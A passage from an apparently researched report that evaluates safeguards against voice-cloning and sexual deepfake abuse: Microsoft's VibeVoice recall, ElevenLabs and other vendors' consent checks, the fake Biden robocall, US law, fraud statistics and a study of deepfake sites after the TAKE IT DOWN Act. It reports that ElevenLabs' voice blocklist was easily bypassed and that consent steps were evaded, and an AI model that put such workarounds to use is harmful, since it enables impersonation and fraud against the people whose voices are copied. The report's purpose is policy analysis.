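Microsoft appears to have deleted only the larger VibeVoice model. The weight files on the page for the smaller one, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, date from the original upload in August 2025, although the maintainers of one community copy wrote that Microsoft had removed the "models". Microsoft had described the larger model as considerably more stable, so it may have considered the smaller one less dangerous. It does not seem to have explained the choice.

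The smaller model can also clone voices, and the code is of little use to an abuser without weights. By removing the code, Microsoft took away the part that other programmers could most easily replace. Outside developers have since announced their own software for the smaller model on Microsoft's page, as cstr did in *GGUF + pure-C++ runtime in CrispASR*. People downloaded the smaller model from Microsoft's page about 35,100 times in the month before 28 July 2026, according to Microsoft's Hugging Face collection *VibeVoice*.

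People also remained interested in the larger model. By August 2026 Hugging Face hosted a community version adapted to one of the most widely used software libraries for AI models. Its page gave no download figure, so it is hard to say how many people downloaded it. By then 85 models on the site cited *VibeVoice Technical Report*, though some were Microsoft's own and not all 85 copy voices. Researchers were still using VibeVoice too, and *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice cloning models, includes it.

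### The first safeguards and the December design

Microsoft's model card, the page that describes a model and its permitted uses, lists several safeguards. The software adds a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark to every recording. Microsoft said it logged requests in scrambled form to detect patterns of abuse and would publish summary statistics every quarter. The terms of use forbid cloning a person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent", passing off generated speech as genuine, and changing a voice live during a call.

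These measures had weaknesses in software that people run on their own computers. Microsoft listed no step for checking that a speaker had consented. It also did not explain how it could log requests on machines it doesn't control, so the logs may cover only its own demonstration. The watermark helps only people who know to ask Microsoft about a suspicious recording. The spoken disclaimer protects listeners better, but it would irritate honest podcasters as well as fraudsters, so both have a reason to look for a version without it. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguards independently.

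Microsoft changed the design in VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller and faster model released on 3 December 2025. It kept the spoken disclaimer but supplied a fixed set of voices, already converted into the form the model needs. According to the model card, Microsoft left out the acoustic tokenizer so that users could not convert their own recordings. Anyone who wants a custom voice has to ask the team. Microsoft said these restrictions would reduce the risk of deepfakes and also help the model start speaking quickly.

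Leaving out a component is a stronger safeguard than terms of use, because a user can ignore the terms but has to replace the missing component. The maintainers of the community copy added support for the new model a day after its release and noted that the model could not clone voices "for now".

The new model is popular despite the restriction. In the month before 28 July 2026, it had about 649,000 downloads, more than 18 times as many as the older model that can clone voices. Many developers evidently just want a computer to read text aloud. The comparison is rough, since the new model is also faster and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. There are no matching figures from before September 2025, so it is unclear whether the recall reduced demand for cloning. Still, because the older model has far fewer downloads, it is harder to see why Microsoft continues to offer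 it.

### What a recall can still achieve

Someone who wants to copy a withheld model has to rebuild it, which took Jemine a year with Google's voice cloning system. VibeVoice had already been released, and a backup containing the original code appeared on the day of the deletion. Such backups make it hard to reverse what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the access ratchet, the way capabilities become easier to obtain.

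Withdrawing a release sooner does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere.

Licences can weaken a recall further. DeepNude's makers could declare that sharing their app broke its terms, though few people listened. But Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute the software. The maintainers of the community copy cite that licence. They made the copy to preserve what Microsoft had removed, and have since added a way to adapt the model to new voices. The recall thus moved some development to people whom Microsoft can't direct and who don't have to adopt any better safeguards it designs.

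A recall also ends official support, which probably has some effect. An abuser who uses a copy of DeepNude risks malware, and one Hacker News user complained in 2026 that VibeVoice's smaller model had no documentation. Such obstacles may deter people with little skill or patience, though one complaint is weak evidence. Abusers who persist can get help and updates from the communities around the copies.

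The clearest result of the recall was the model Microsoft released in December. The company could have released that model first, in August, and considered requests for custom voices afterwards. It could then have tightened the rules without withdrawing a public release.

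## Safeguards at companies that sell voice cloning

Microsoft lost control of VibeVoice because people could keep their own copies. A company that sells voice cloning as an online service keeps the model on its own computers, so it can refuse customers, record who made each clip and change the rules later. But ElevenLabs, now one of the best-known sellers, tightened its rules only after people abused its product, and an earlier company, Lyrebird, relied mainly on warning the public.

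### Lyrebird

Lyrebird was a spin-off from the MILA laboratory at the University of Montréal, with the deep learning researchers Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio as advisers. In 2017 it presented software that could copy a voice from 60 seconds of audio and, according to the chip maker NVIDIA, generate 1,000 sentences in less than half a second.

In a short ethics statement on its website, quoted by Scientific American, Lyrebird warned that people could use the software to tamper with audio evidence or assume someone else's identity, and added, "We hope that everyone will soon be aware that such technology exists". Jose Sotelo, one of the three founders, told KQED that the danger was part of the reason for releasing the software. He argued that people who saw a picture of him on the moon would probably assume it was fake because they know about image editing.

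That comparison works best for absurd claims. A frightened phone call from a daughter is plausible, and even a parent who has heard of voice cloning may not dare to hang up. Arshad (2026) reported on such a call in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, nine years after Lyrebird's statement. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion recommended that families agree on a safe word. A safe word is more useful than general awareness because it gives the parent something to check.

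Descript, which makes software for editing audio and video, bought Lyrebird in 2019. By 2025 Descript required a recorded statement of consent before it would clone a voice. This moved responsibility from listeners, who had been expected to be suspicious, to the company. Descript probably lost few honest customers over the requirement, since a podcaster who wants to correct her own recording can easily read out a statement.

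### ElevenLabs in 2023

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by former employees of Google and Palantir, opened a test version of its cloning tool in January 2023. Within days, according to Vice, members of the forum 4chan appeared to have used it to imitate celebrities, including the actress Emma Watson, saying racist and other offensive things. Another clip imitated Joe Biden announcing that he was sending troops to Ukraine.

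ElevenLabs at first let people clone voices for free and anonymously. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported that the company blamed the abuse on these free accounts and restricted cloning to paying customers. Fortune (2023) described this restriction as one of the company's first steps. ElevenLabs also said that it had always been able to trace a clip to the user who made it, and promised a tool that would let anyone check whether a clip came from ElevenLabs. The payment rule made tracing more useful, because tracing a clip to an anonymous account achieves little.

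### The fake Biden call

Less than two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in an imitation of Biden's voice. It told them to "save" their vote for the general election, although they could vote in both. Caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former Democratic official in the state who was campaigning for Biden. The League of Women Voters, which later sued over the calls, said that the political consultant Steve Kramer took only 36 hours to create and send them.

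The fraud detection company Pindrop cleaned up a recording of the call and shared it with Bloomberg News. Bloomberg ran the cleaned recording through ElevenLabs' public classifier, which returned an 84 percent match with the company's technology, according to Fortune (2024). ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. The company had about 40 employees at the time, five of whom handled content moderation.

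This was quick and useful, but it did not by itself lead to Kramer. A New Orleans magician told NBC News in February that Kramer had paid him to make the recording, and Kramer then admitted arranging the calls. Officials had meanwhile traced the calls through the telephone companies. A voice company's records lead to the person who used the account, but someone else may have ordered the clip or sent it to voters.

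Most of the legal consequences fell on Kramer and the telephone companies:

- Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay a $1 million fine, as WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reported. Carriers must verify that callers own the numbers they display, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had found that Lingo did this badly. CyberScoop adds that Lingo had to hire a senior manager who understood the verification system.
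- The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. A state jury acquitted him the following June of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to New England Public Media's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).
- Two other companies involved in distributing the calls, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation, settled the League's lawsuit. The court approved the agreement in May 2025, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens*.
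- In November 2025, a federal court ruled against Kramer after he failed to appear. It awarded three voters $22,500 and permanently barred him from running similar campaigns.

Kramer said he would not pay the voters and has also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). The penalties may therefore have more influence on telephone companies, which have licences and assets to protect, than on people like him.

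After the call, ElevenLabs announced a list of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone, including those of political candidates. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* soon reported that the block did not reliably prevent cloning of even Biden's voice.

Some later abuse did not involve cloning. In December 2024 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Russian influence campaign had very likely used ElevenLabs' software to narrate misleading videos about Ukraine. Checks on whose voice a customer copies would not have stopped this, because a narrator does not need to sound like a particular person.

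### How the safeguards work

In the simplest consent check, the speaker reads a given phrase aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends a sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model. The recording should come directly from a microphone, and part of the wording should be new, so that audio from an old interview can't be used. This can stop a student who has only videos of a classmate from cloning the classmate's voice. Hugging Face acknowledges that the method is not foolproof.

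A stronger version also compares voices. In ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA, the customer reads a newly generated text aloud, and speaker verification software checks whether the voice matches the uploaded sample. If the check works, customers can clone only their own voices, which protects private people as well as celebrities. The check is less secure against someone who already has a good clone of another person's voice, since the ASVspoof contests showed that cloned voices can fool such software.

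The check also excludes some people who would benefit from cloning. Someone who has lost her speech can't read a sentence aloud for comparison with her old recordings, and the dead can't consent. Companies need a separate procedure for such cases, probably with a human reviewer. When the video company D-ID recreated victims of domestic violence for a campaign, it asked their families for permission and let them help write the scripts.

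Blocking known voices requires no cooperation from the speaker. The company compares each uploaded sample with a list of voices and refuses any sample that matches. According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures in 2025. Such a list can stop pranksters and some political impersonators, but it doesn't protect a private citizen whose voice a fraudster has found on Facebook. It can also prevent satire of politicians, who have less claim than private citizens to be protected from satire.

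Payment records mainly deter people who would be embarrassed or prosecuted if identified, such as pranksters and angry former partners. They are less likely to deter professional fraudsters, who are used to hiding their identity. The price is hardly an obstacle, since Fora Soft (2026) puts ElevenLabs' cheapest plan with cloning at $6 a month.

Some companies also check the text that customers want spoken. ElevenLabs uses automated systems to detect possible scams, hate speech and sexual exploitation of children, and can block some of this material before generating the audio. This may stop a fraudster who types in a well-known script. It is less useful against one who clones a grandson's voice to say that he has had an accident, because an audiobook might contain the same words.

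Watermarks and classifiers help identify synthetic clips after they are made. A watermarking program changes the sound in ways that listeners shouldn't notice but a matching detector can find. In 2026 ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A classifier learns to recognize the traces that a company's models leave in the audio, so it needs no added signal. ElevenLabs' AI Speech Classifier examines up to a minute of audio and returns the probability that the company's technology produced it.

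Neither tool prevents a scam call, since nobody checks a recording while someone who sounds like a relative is begging for money. They help journalists, investigators and perhaps a later victim, if somebody kept the recording. A negative result is weak evidence that a voice is real, because another company's software could have produced it. But identifying one company's output is easier than recognising synthetic voices in general, and general detectors still often fail.

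ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes these measures as overlapping layers, so that if a customer evades one, others remain. The company concedes in *Safety* that no such system is perfect. Neither source gives figures for blocked clones or banned accounts, which would help outsiders judge the layers.

ElevenLabs requires verification, the strongest check, for Professional Voice Cloning, its more accurate tool, which costs $22 a month. This seems to be the product fraudsters need least, because the cheaper instant version needs much less audio and its copies may be good enough for a short, distressing phone call.

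### Consumer Reports' test and a later audit

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a test of six free or cheap voice cloning services. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings and looked at what each company did to confirm the speaker's consent. They concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps. The table combines the results in IT Brew (2025) and NBC Miami with details of the sign-up process from Thomas Claburn's article in The Register.

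| Service | Consent step | Name and email enough to open an account | How the step held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer declares a right to the voice | No | No technical obstacle |
| Speechify | Customer declares a right to the voice | Yes | No technical obstacle |
| PlayHT | Customer declares a right to the voice | Yes | No technical obstacle |
| Lovo | Customer declares a right to the voice | Yes | No technical obstacle |
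| Resemble AI | Live recording | No | Testers got around it easily |
| Descript | Recorded statement of consent | Yes | Harder to evade, but not secure |

Asking customers to tick a box confirming that they have permission to clone a voice may have some legal value, because a customer who lies has broken the terms of use. But it stops only people who didn't realise they needed permission.

ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, used Voice CAPTCHA and blocked public figures. This is consistent with the result, since the employee was not a celebrity and the testers didn't have to pass a voice comparison. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study was small, relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves, and did not get answers from all of them. These weaknesses matter more for the study's findings on how companies handle customer data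 than for the cloning test, where a single success shows that the safeguard can fail. The test could not show how often real abusers succeed.

Sixteen months later, law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined Speechify for the Consumer Federation of America. They opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that the service had added a script for customers to read, but that neither this nor the old declaration established consent. The students also entered the texts of known frauds, such as a grandchild's plea for bail money, and the service produced audio for all of them. It also produced the New Hampshire message in a clone of Biden's voice.

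The Federation wrote the complaint to persuade regulators to act, so it had no reason to look for evidence in the company's favour. Soon afterwards, on 23 September 2026, Speechify tightened at least part of its service. Software developers who connect to its system can no longer just declare that they have the speaker's consent. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, they must now complete a check that proves the speaker agreed. The timing suggests that the complaint may have helped, though Speechify could have planned the change earlier. Another test would show whether the new check works and whether it also applies to people who use the website.

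### US rules on cloned voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires callers to get permission from the people they phone before using an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that the act covers AI-generated voices, which gave regulators and state attorneys general a direct way to pursue callers who use them without that permission. The act does not require callers to get permission from the person whose voice they imitate.

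The ruling is most useful against mass calls that pass through identifiable companies, like those in New Hampshire. It adds less against someone who phones one grandmother with a cloned voice, because that is already fraud and the caller is hard to find.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. Consumer Reports (2025) noted that the rule did not cover impersonating private individuals, and that no federal law specifically prohibited cloning someone's voice without consent. It reported that more than 75,000 people supported its call for stronger action, and asked the FTC to resume work on a rule about individuals (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). Some states have gone further, including Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act protects people against unauthorised copies of their voices,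 and Pennsylvania and Washington, which have laws on digital forgery.

Regulators might also hold the voice companies responsible. According to Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans*, the FTC has considered whether a platform can be liable when it knows people use its tools for impersonation. Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America argue that weak safeguards may already break consumer protection law. If a court agreed, relying on a tick-box would cost a company more than running a check that works.

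The FTC also tried to encourage technical defences with a prize contest, the Voice Cloning Challenge, and announced the winners in April 2024. One team proposed a microphone that confirms during recording that the sound comes from a living person. Another winning entry, DeFake, adds small distortions to a recording so that cloning software copies the voice badly. A third, AI Detect, was designed to detect synthetic speech, and Pindrop received a separate award for its own detection system.

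DeFake would protect people who process their recordings before posting them, but not those who already have years of unprocessed video online. The microphone would help a broadcaster prove that an interview is genuine, but it would help a family only if ordinary phones included the technology. The contest rewarded promising ideas and did not measure whether they reduced fraud.

### The Partnership on AI's framework

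Voice companies have also made voluntary commitments. In February 2023 the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that had helped to organise Facebook's detection contest, published guidelines for organisations that build, create or distribute synthetic media. Supporters had to submit case studies of how they applied the guidelines. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) analysed the first 11 case studies in *From Principles to Practices*.

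Respeecher, a voice cloning company that often works for the entertainment industry, wanted to prevent misuse but had doubts about labels that audiences would notice. It reported that creators worried that a spoken notice that a character's voice is synthetic could spoil a film. Leibowicz and Cardona still recommend labelling creative work, but in ways that suit it. A notice in the credits would tell viewers enough, and an inaudible watermark would help if someone later took the voice out of context.

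Respeecher can check consent more easily than a cheap website open to everyone. It has a limited number of film studios as clients and can ask each for proof of an actor's permission, and the studios have reputations to protect and legal departments. The same procedure would be slow and expensive for a service with millions of customers. Respeecher's example therefore shows that requiring consent is practical in professional work, but it is weaker evidence that the same is true for products like those Consumer Reports tested.

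Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge that companies often use voluntary rules to hold off regulation, and say they could require supporters to report on their practices but not to follow the rules strictly. The companies chose what to write about in their case studies, and some were much more specific than others. A case study can explain why a company chose a safeguard, but an independent test like Consumer Reports' is better evidence of whether it works.

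### Whether fraud fell

Reported impersonation fraud has grown since these safeguards appeared. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, put losses to people posing as government officials at $394 million in 2023, $406 million in 2024 and $798 million in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America cites FTC figures of $3.5 billion in losses to all impostors in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total.

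These totals don't measure how much voice cloning contributed. Much impersonation happens by email or text message, and a fraudster who pretends to be a tax official can use his own voice. The growth also doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, because losses might have grown faster without them.

The FBI counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its 2025 report. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for about 70 percent of the AI-related losses. The table lists investment fraud and four other types of fraud in which a cloned voice could be useful.

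| Type of fraud, 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

The investment frauds involved chatbots, invented profiles and fake videos of celebrities as well as voices. The category closest to voice cloning is "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these, out of $20.9 billion in total losses. Some may have lost their savings, and the figure does not measure how frightened they were.

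The true figure could be much higher. As PPC Land explains, the FBI's AI figures depend on what people mention in their complaints, and a grandfather who still believes he spoke to his grandson's lawyer won't mention a cloned voice. Other victims may blame AI when the caller was a skilled human impersonator on a poor phone line. The FBI takes the gap between the AI-related investment losses and the $8.6 billion total as a sign that many victims don't notice AI. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

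Investigators could learn more by collecting voicemails and calls from confirmed scams each year and running them through the main companies' classifiers and watermark detectors. If one company's share of the recordings fell after it introduced voice comparison while the others' shares grew, the abuse had probably moved to those companies. The sample would be imperfect because few people record their calls, and a poor telephone connection can hide the traces that the detectors look for. Pindrop had to clean up the Biden recording before Bloomberg tested it.

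### Traceable services and free models

The New Hampshire case is the best evidence that traceability helps, because the software was identified within days and the user lost their account. Free voice cloning programs had been available since 2019, but the person who made the recording chose a commercial service, presumably because it was easier to use or sounded better. Many abusers will make the same choice, especially if they act on impulse or don't expect anyone to investigate.

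Someone who plans a serious fraud has more reason to avoid a service that keeps records. If he runs a free model on his own computer, he needs no account or payment, and no company can ban him. When ElevenLabs launched its classifier, it argued that a company can enforce safeguards that open-source models often lack, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. The Consumer Reports study's author accepted that open-source software complicates the matter.

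Free models weaken the case for consent checks but don't remove it, because a check takes an honest customer only a minute and, like Roop's filter, may still deter casual abusers. How much it deters them depends on how good the free models are, and voice companies have some influence over that. Resemble AI, whose paid service had one of the two better consent steps in the 2025 test, released its free cloning model Chatterbox the same year.

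## What happened when hosts and lawmakers removed sites and models

Many operators of websites that distribute sexual deepfakes don't want to check for consent, so lawmakers and the companies that supply these sites have tried to restrict them. Graphics and speech researchers had little part in this. The effects of these restrictions are easier to evaluate than those of adding an ethics section to a paper or withholding a model, because the restrictions took effect on known dates and other sites kept public records of what people posted before and after.

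### The House vote and the end of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them on request. President Trump signed it on 19 May.

MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May, between the vote and the signature. The site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The provider may have been reacting to the vote, but nobody has confirmed this.

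Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites where people share or request sexual deepfakes. One was the forum 4chan, and they called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted posts from November 2024 through September 2025 but did not collect pictures.

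### How a synthetic control works

To measure the effect of the vote and the closure, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had to estimate how many posts there would have been without either event. They based this estimate on other parts of the same site, which the events should not have affected, using the synthetic control method.

Suppose a forum has a deepfake section and two ordinary sections, and a new law passes after the third week. In the first three weeks, the number of posts in the deepfake section equals three quarters of the posts in the first ordinary section plus one quarter of the posts in the second.

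| Week | Section 1 | Section 2 | Mixture of the two | Deepfake section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 120 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 120 | 240 | 150 | 150 |
| 4, after the law | 140 | 260 | 170 | 230 |

In the fourth week, the same mixture gives an estimate of 170 posts for the deepfake section without the law. The section actually received 230, so the law's estimated effect is 60 extra posts a week. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 80, because it would have included growth across the whole forum.

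In a real study, software chooses weights that aren't negative, add up to one, and make the mixture follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The estimate is reliable only if the event did not affect the ordinary sections and nothing else affected the deepfake section at about the same time.

Researchers then check whether the gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each ordinary section as if the event had affected it. For every section, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it, so that a section with a poor fit from the start doesn't look remarkable. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 27 sections, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037. With only ten sections, the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, however large the effect.

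### Results on the three sites

Activity rose above the estimate in most sections Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined. They counted a contributor as newly active if that person had not posted in the previous two months.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
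| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Website A provides the best measure of abuse. Its rules limit the deepfake section to adults with some degree of fame, so nearly everything there is probably a sexual deepfake of a real person. Because of this limit, researchers can learn little from the site about the abuse of classmates or former partners.

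The categories on Website B are looser. "AI-generated" covers anything made with AI tools, which presumably includes pictures of people who don't exist. The changes in "Fakes" and "Celebrities" were small enough to be due to chance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also warn that people may have changed their labels instead of their behaviour. Someone nervous about the new law might post the same picture but leave off the "Celebrities" tag.

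On 4chan, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts on a board where people ask others to find or make sexual material. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts and judged 86.1 percent to be requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. This board had by far the largest increase, but the statistical support for it is weaker than for the increases on Website A and in the "AI-generated" section of Website B. The researchers treat a p-value of 0.1 as significant because it was the lowest they could have obtained with ten boards, but this is a generous threshold. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so the vote came just as all its boards were recovering.

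### What could explain the increase

The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. It is also unclear whether either event caused the growth on Website A. Posts there began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, more than a month before the vote, so people who left MrDeepFakes in May can't account for the initial rise.

British law is another possible cause. Many websites had until 16 March to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated their calculation with that date as the start and found similar increases, of 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. The growth is therefore real, but they could not tell whether users were anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one, or neither.

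Better software could also have produced much of the increase. A better image model makes deepfakes easier to produce, but not the ordinary pornography in the comparison sections. An improvement in the tools during those months would therefore have raised the number of deepfakes but not the estimate, and would look just like an effect of the law. A section for AI-generated pictures of invented people would have been a better comparison, but none of the sites kept one separate.

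The study also did not follow individual users from one site to another, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro infer displacement from the growth of other sites. The sizes of the sites suggest that displacement can't be the whole explanation. According to figures they take from Han and colleagues, MrDeepFakes had collected 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors by late 2023, or roughly 160 posts a week since it opened. Website A's weekly posts rose by more than four times that number. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepFakes mostly hosted videos, which take longer to make than pictures, and it was still growing when the data were collected. But even if every contributor had moved to Website A, its increase would probably have been smaller than the one observed.

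The best-known site closed just after Congress acted, and activity on three other sites did not visibly fall afterwards. The evidence supports this finding better than Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's broader conclusion that the pressure mainly redistributed activity. The finding is still discouraging, since a strong deterrent should have reduced activity on all three.

In an earlier case, two large sites for sex advertisements closed in 2018, within weeks of Congress passing laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recount that economists found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and that advertising had grown on offshore sites within months. MrDeepFakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned the original deepfakes forum.

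### The removal duties since May 2026

The study's data end nearly eight months before the TAKE IT DOWN Act began requiring platforms to remove content. They cover a period when publishing a sexual deepfake was already a federal crime, but victims could not yet use the Act to have one taken down.

The Take It Down Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part of the Act, platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. A new fake of the same woman is not an identical copy, so she has to find and report it separately.

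Images can also spread widely on a large platform well before the two-day deadline. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in January 2024 one post of sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X in 17 hours. Removal after two days would still help most victims, whose pictures attract far less attention and may otherwise stay online for years.

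Shortly before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, of their duties. On 20 May it warned 12 companies offering undressing tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that each violation could cost them up to $53,088. It does not appear to have announced a case against any of the 12 since. The Act also fits these companies poorly because it deals with images on a platform, while an undressing site can give the picture directly to the customer, who then shares it somewhere else.

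The three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied handle removal requests differently. Website B generally seems to comply. Website A offers no formal way to make a request, and it is unclear which country's law applies to it. 4chan explains how to submit one, but its posts vanish within days, often before anyone could process a request. By then, other people may have saved the pictures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the three sites during their study.

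No published study seems to have measured abuse before and after May 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from the European Union, which has no fixed deadline for removal. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members.

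That headline figure combines three groups. The team found manipulated sexual images online of eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that combined their portrait or biography with a link to an undressing tool. For 37, a search engine still listed a result with their name, although the material may have been removed or never existed. Some members fall into more than one group. A false search result can still humiliate a politician, but it is a different problem from an image that anyone can view.

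Shultz and colleagues also found search results for 26 members that led to defunct websites, for example ones that authorities had seized. They recommend that search engines automatically delete all results for a seized site. They criticise the European rules for applying only after the harm has occurred, for leaving victims to find the images, and for placing the strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. The first two criticisms also apply to the American Act.

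### CivitAI's models of real people

Removing pictures leaves the models that make them in place. From its launch in November 2022, CivitAI let users share versions of image models they had trained to depict a particular person. Most of these are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small files that adjust a general image model without retraining all of it. Some creators said they needed only 20 photographs of the person.

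In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models labeled "Celebrity" on CivitAI at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weights image model that people could adapt cheaply. Uploads reached almost 2,400 in December.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 versions of Flux and another popular open model, Stable Diffusion, on CivitAI and Hugging Face to find out whom they depicted. Using the names and descriptions, they identified 2,083 as models of real people, and 96 percent of those depicted women. On CivitAI, the label "celebrity" was loose enough to include a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

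For ethical reasons, the team did not generate any images, so they could not establish how many of the models people used for sexual deepfakes. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had the tag "nude". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because CivitAI prohibited suggestive pictures of real people. It still allowed models of real people if the sample pictures were not suggestive. Download counts are also an uncertain measure of use, because some people never use what they download, while others may make thousands of pictures with one file.

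CivitAI first acted against requests. Its bounty market lets users offer a reward in the site's own currency for the best version of what they request. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 of which targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual by the site's ratings, but people often asked for a LoRA rather than a single picture, and the buyer can use that privately for any purpose. The average sexual bounty of any kind was worth about $6.

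In August 2024 CivitAI banned bounties involving real people, yet such requests continued to appear. The site was also supposed to display a notice on requests that involved a real person, with a way for that person to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the requests that were not openly sexual but on only 14 of the 24 openly sexual ones.

Ghosh and colleagues show that the requests continued after the ban. They do not compare how many people posted before and after it, so the ban may still have reduced that number. Their public data cover the ten months before the ban and the five months after, so another researcher could make this comparison, using other kinds of bounty as a control.

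CivitAI extended the ban to models of real people across the whole site in May 2025, after both studies had finished collecting data. Relying on press reports, Qiwei and colleagues write that the models "simply migrated" to Hugging Face, but they do not say how many moved or how often people downloaded them there. Hugging Face already prohibited publishing content about people without their explicit consent, which was stricter than CivitAI's rules, but it did not enforce this consistently.

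The earlier count is a baseline for measuring the move. Of the 2,083 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues identified, 197 were on Hugging Face and the rest on CivitAI. Repeating the search now would show how many of the missing models have reappeared, but it would miss those that people keep on their own computers or exchange in private groups.

A site can keep some models out by screening for them. CivitAI reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for realistic pictures of minors. They suggest that sites could also ban the most active uploaders, one of whom had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. However, about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one model, so banning prolific users would not stop them.

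### Undressing websites and the companies that serve them

Customers of undressing websites don't even have to find an AI model themselves. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, by Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, examined 20 popular sites as they were in August 2024. Nineteen were explicitly about undressing women. None checked whether the person in the picture had agreed. Seven stated that the person pictured should be an adult, but only in their terms of service.

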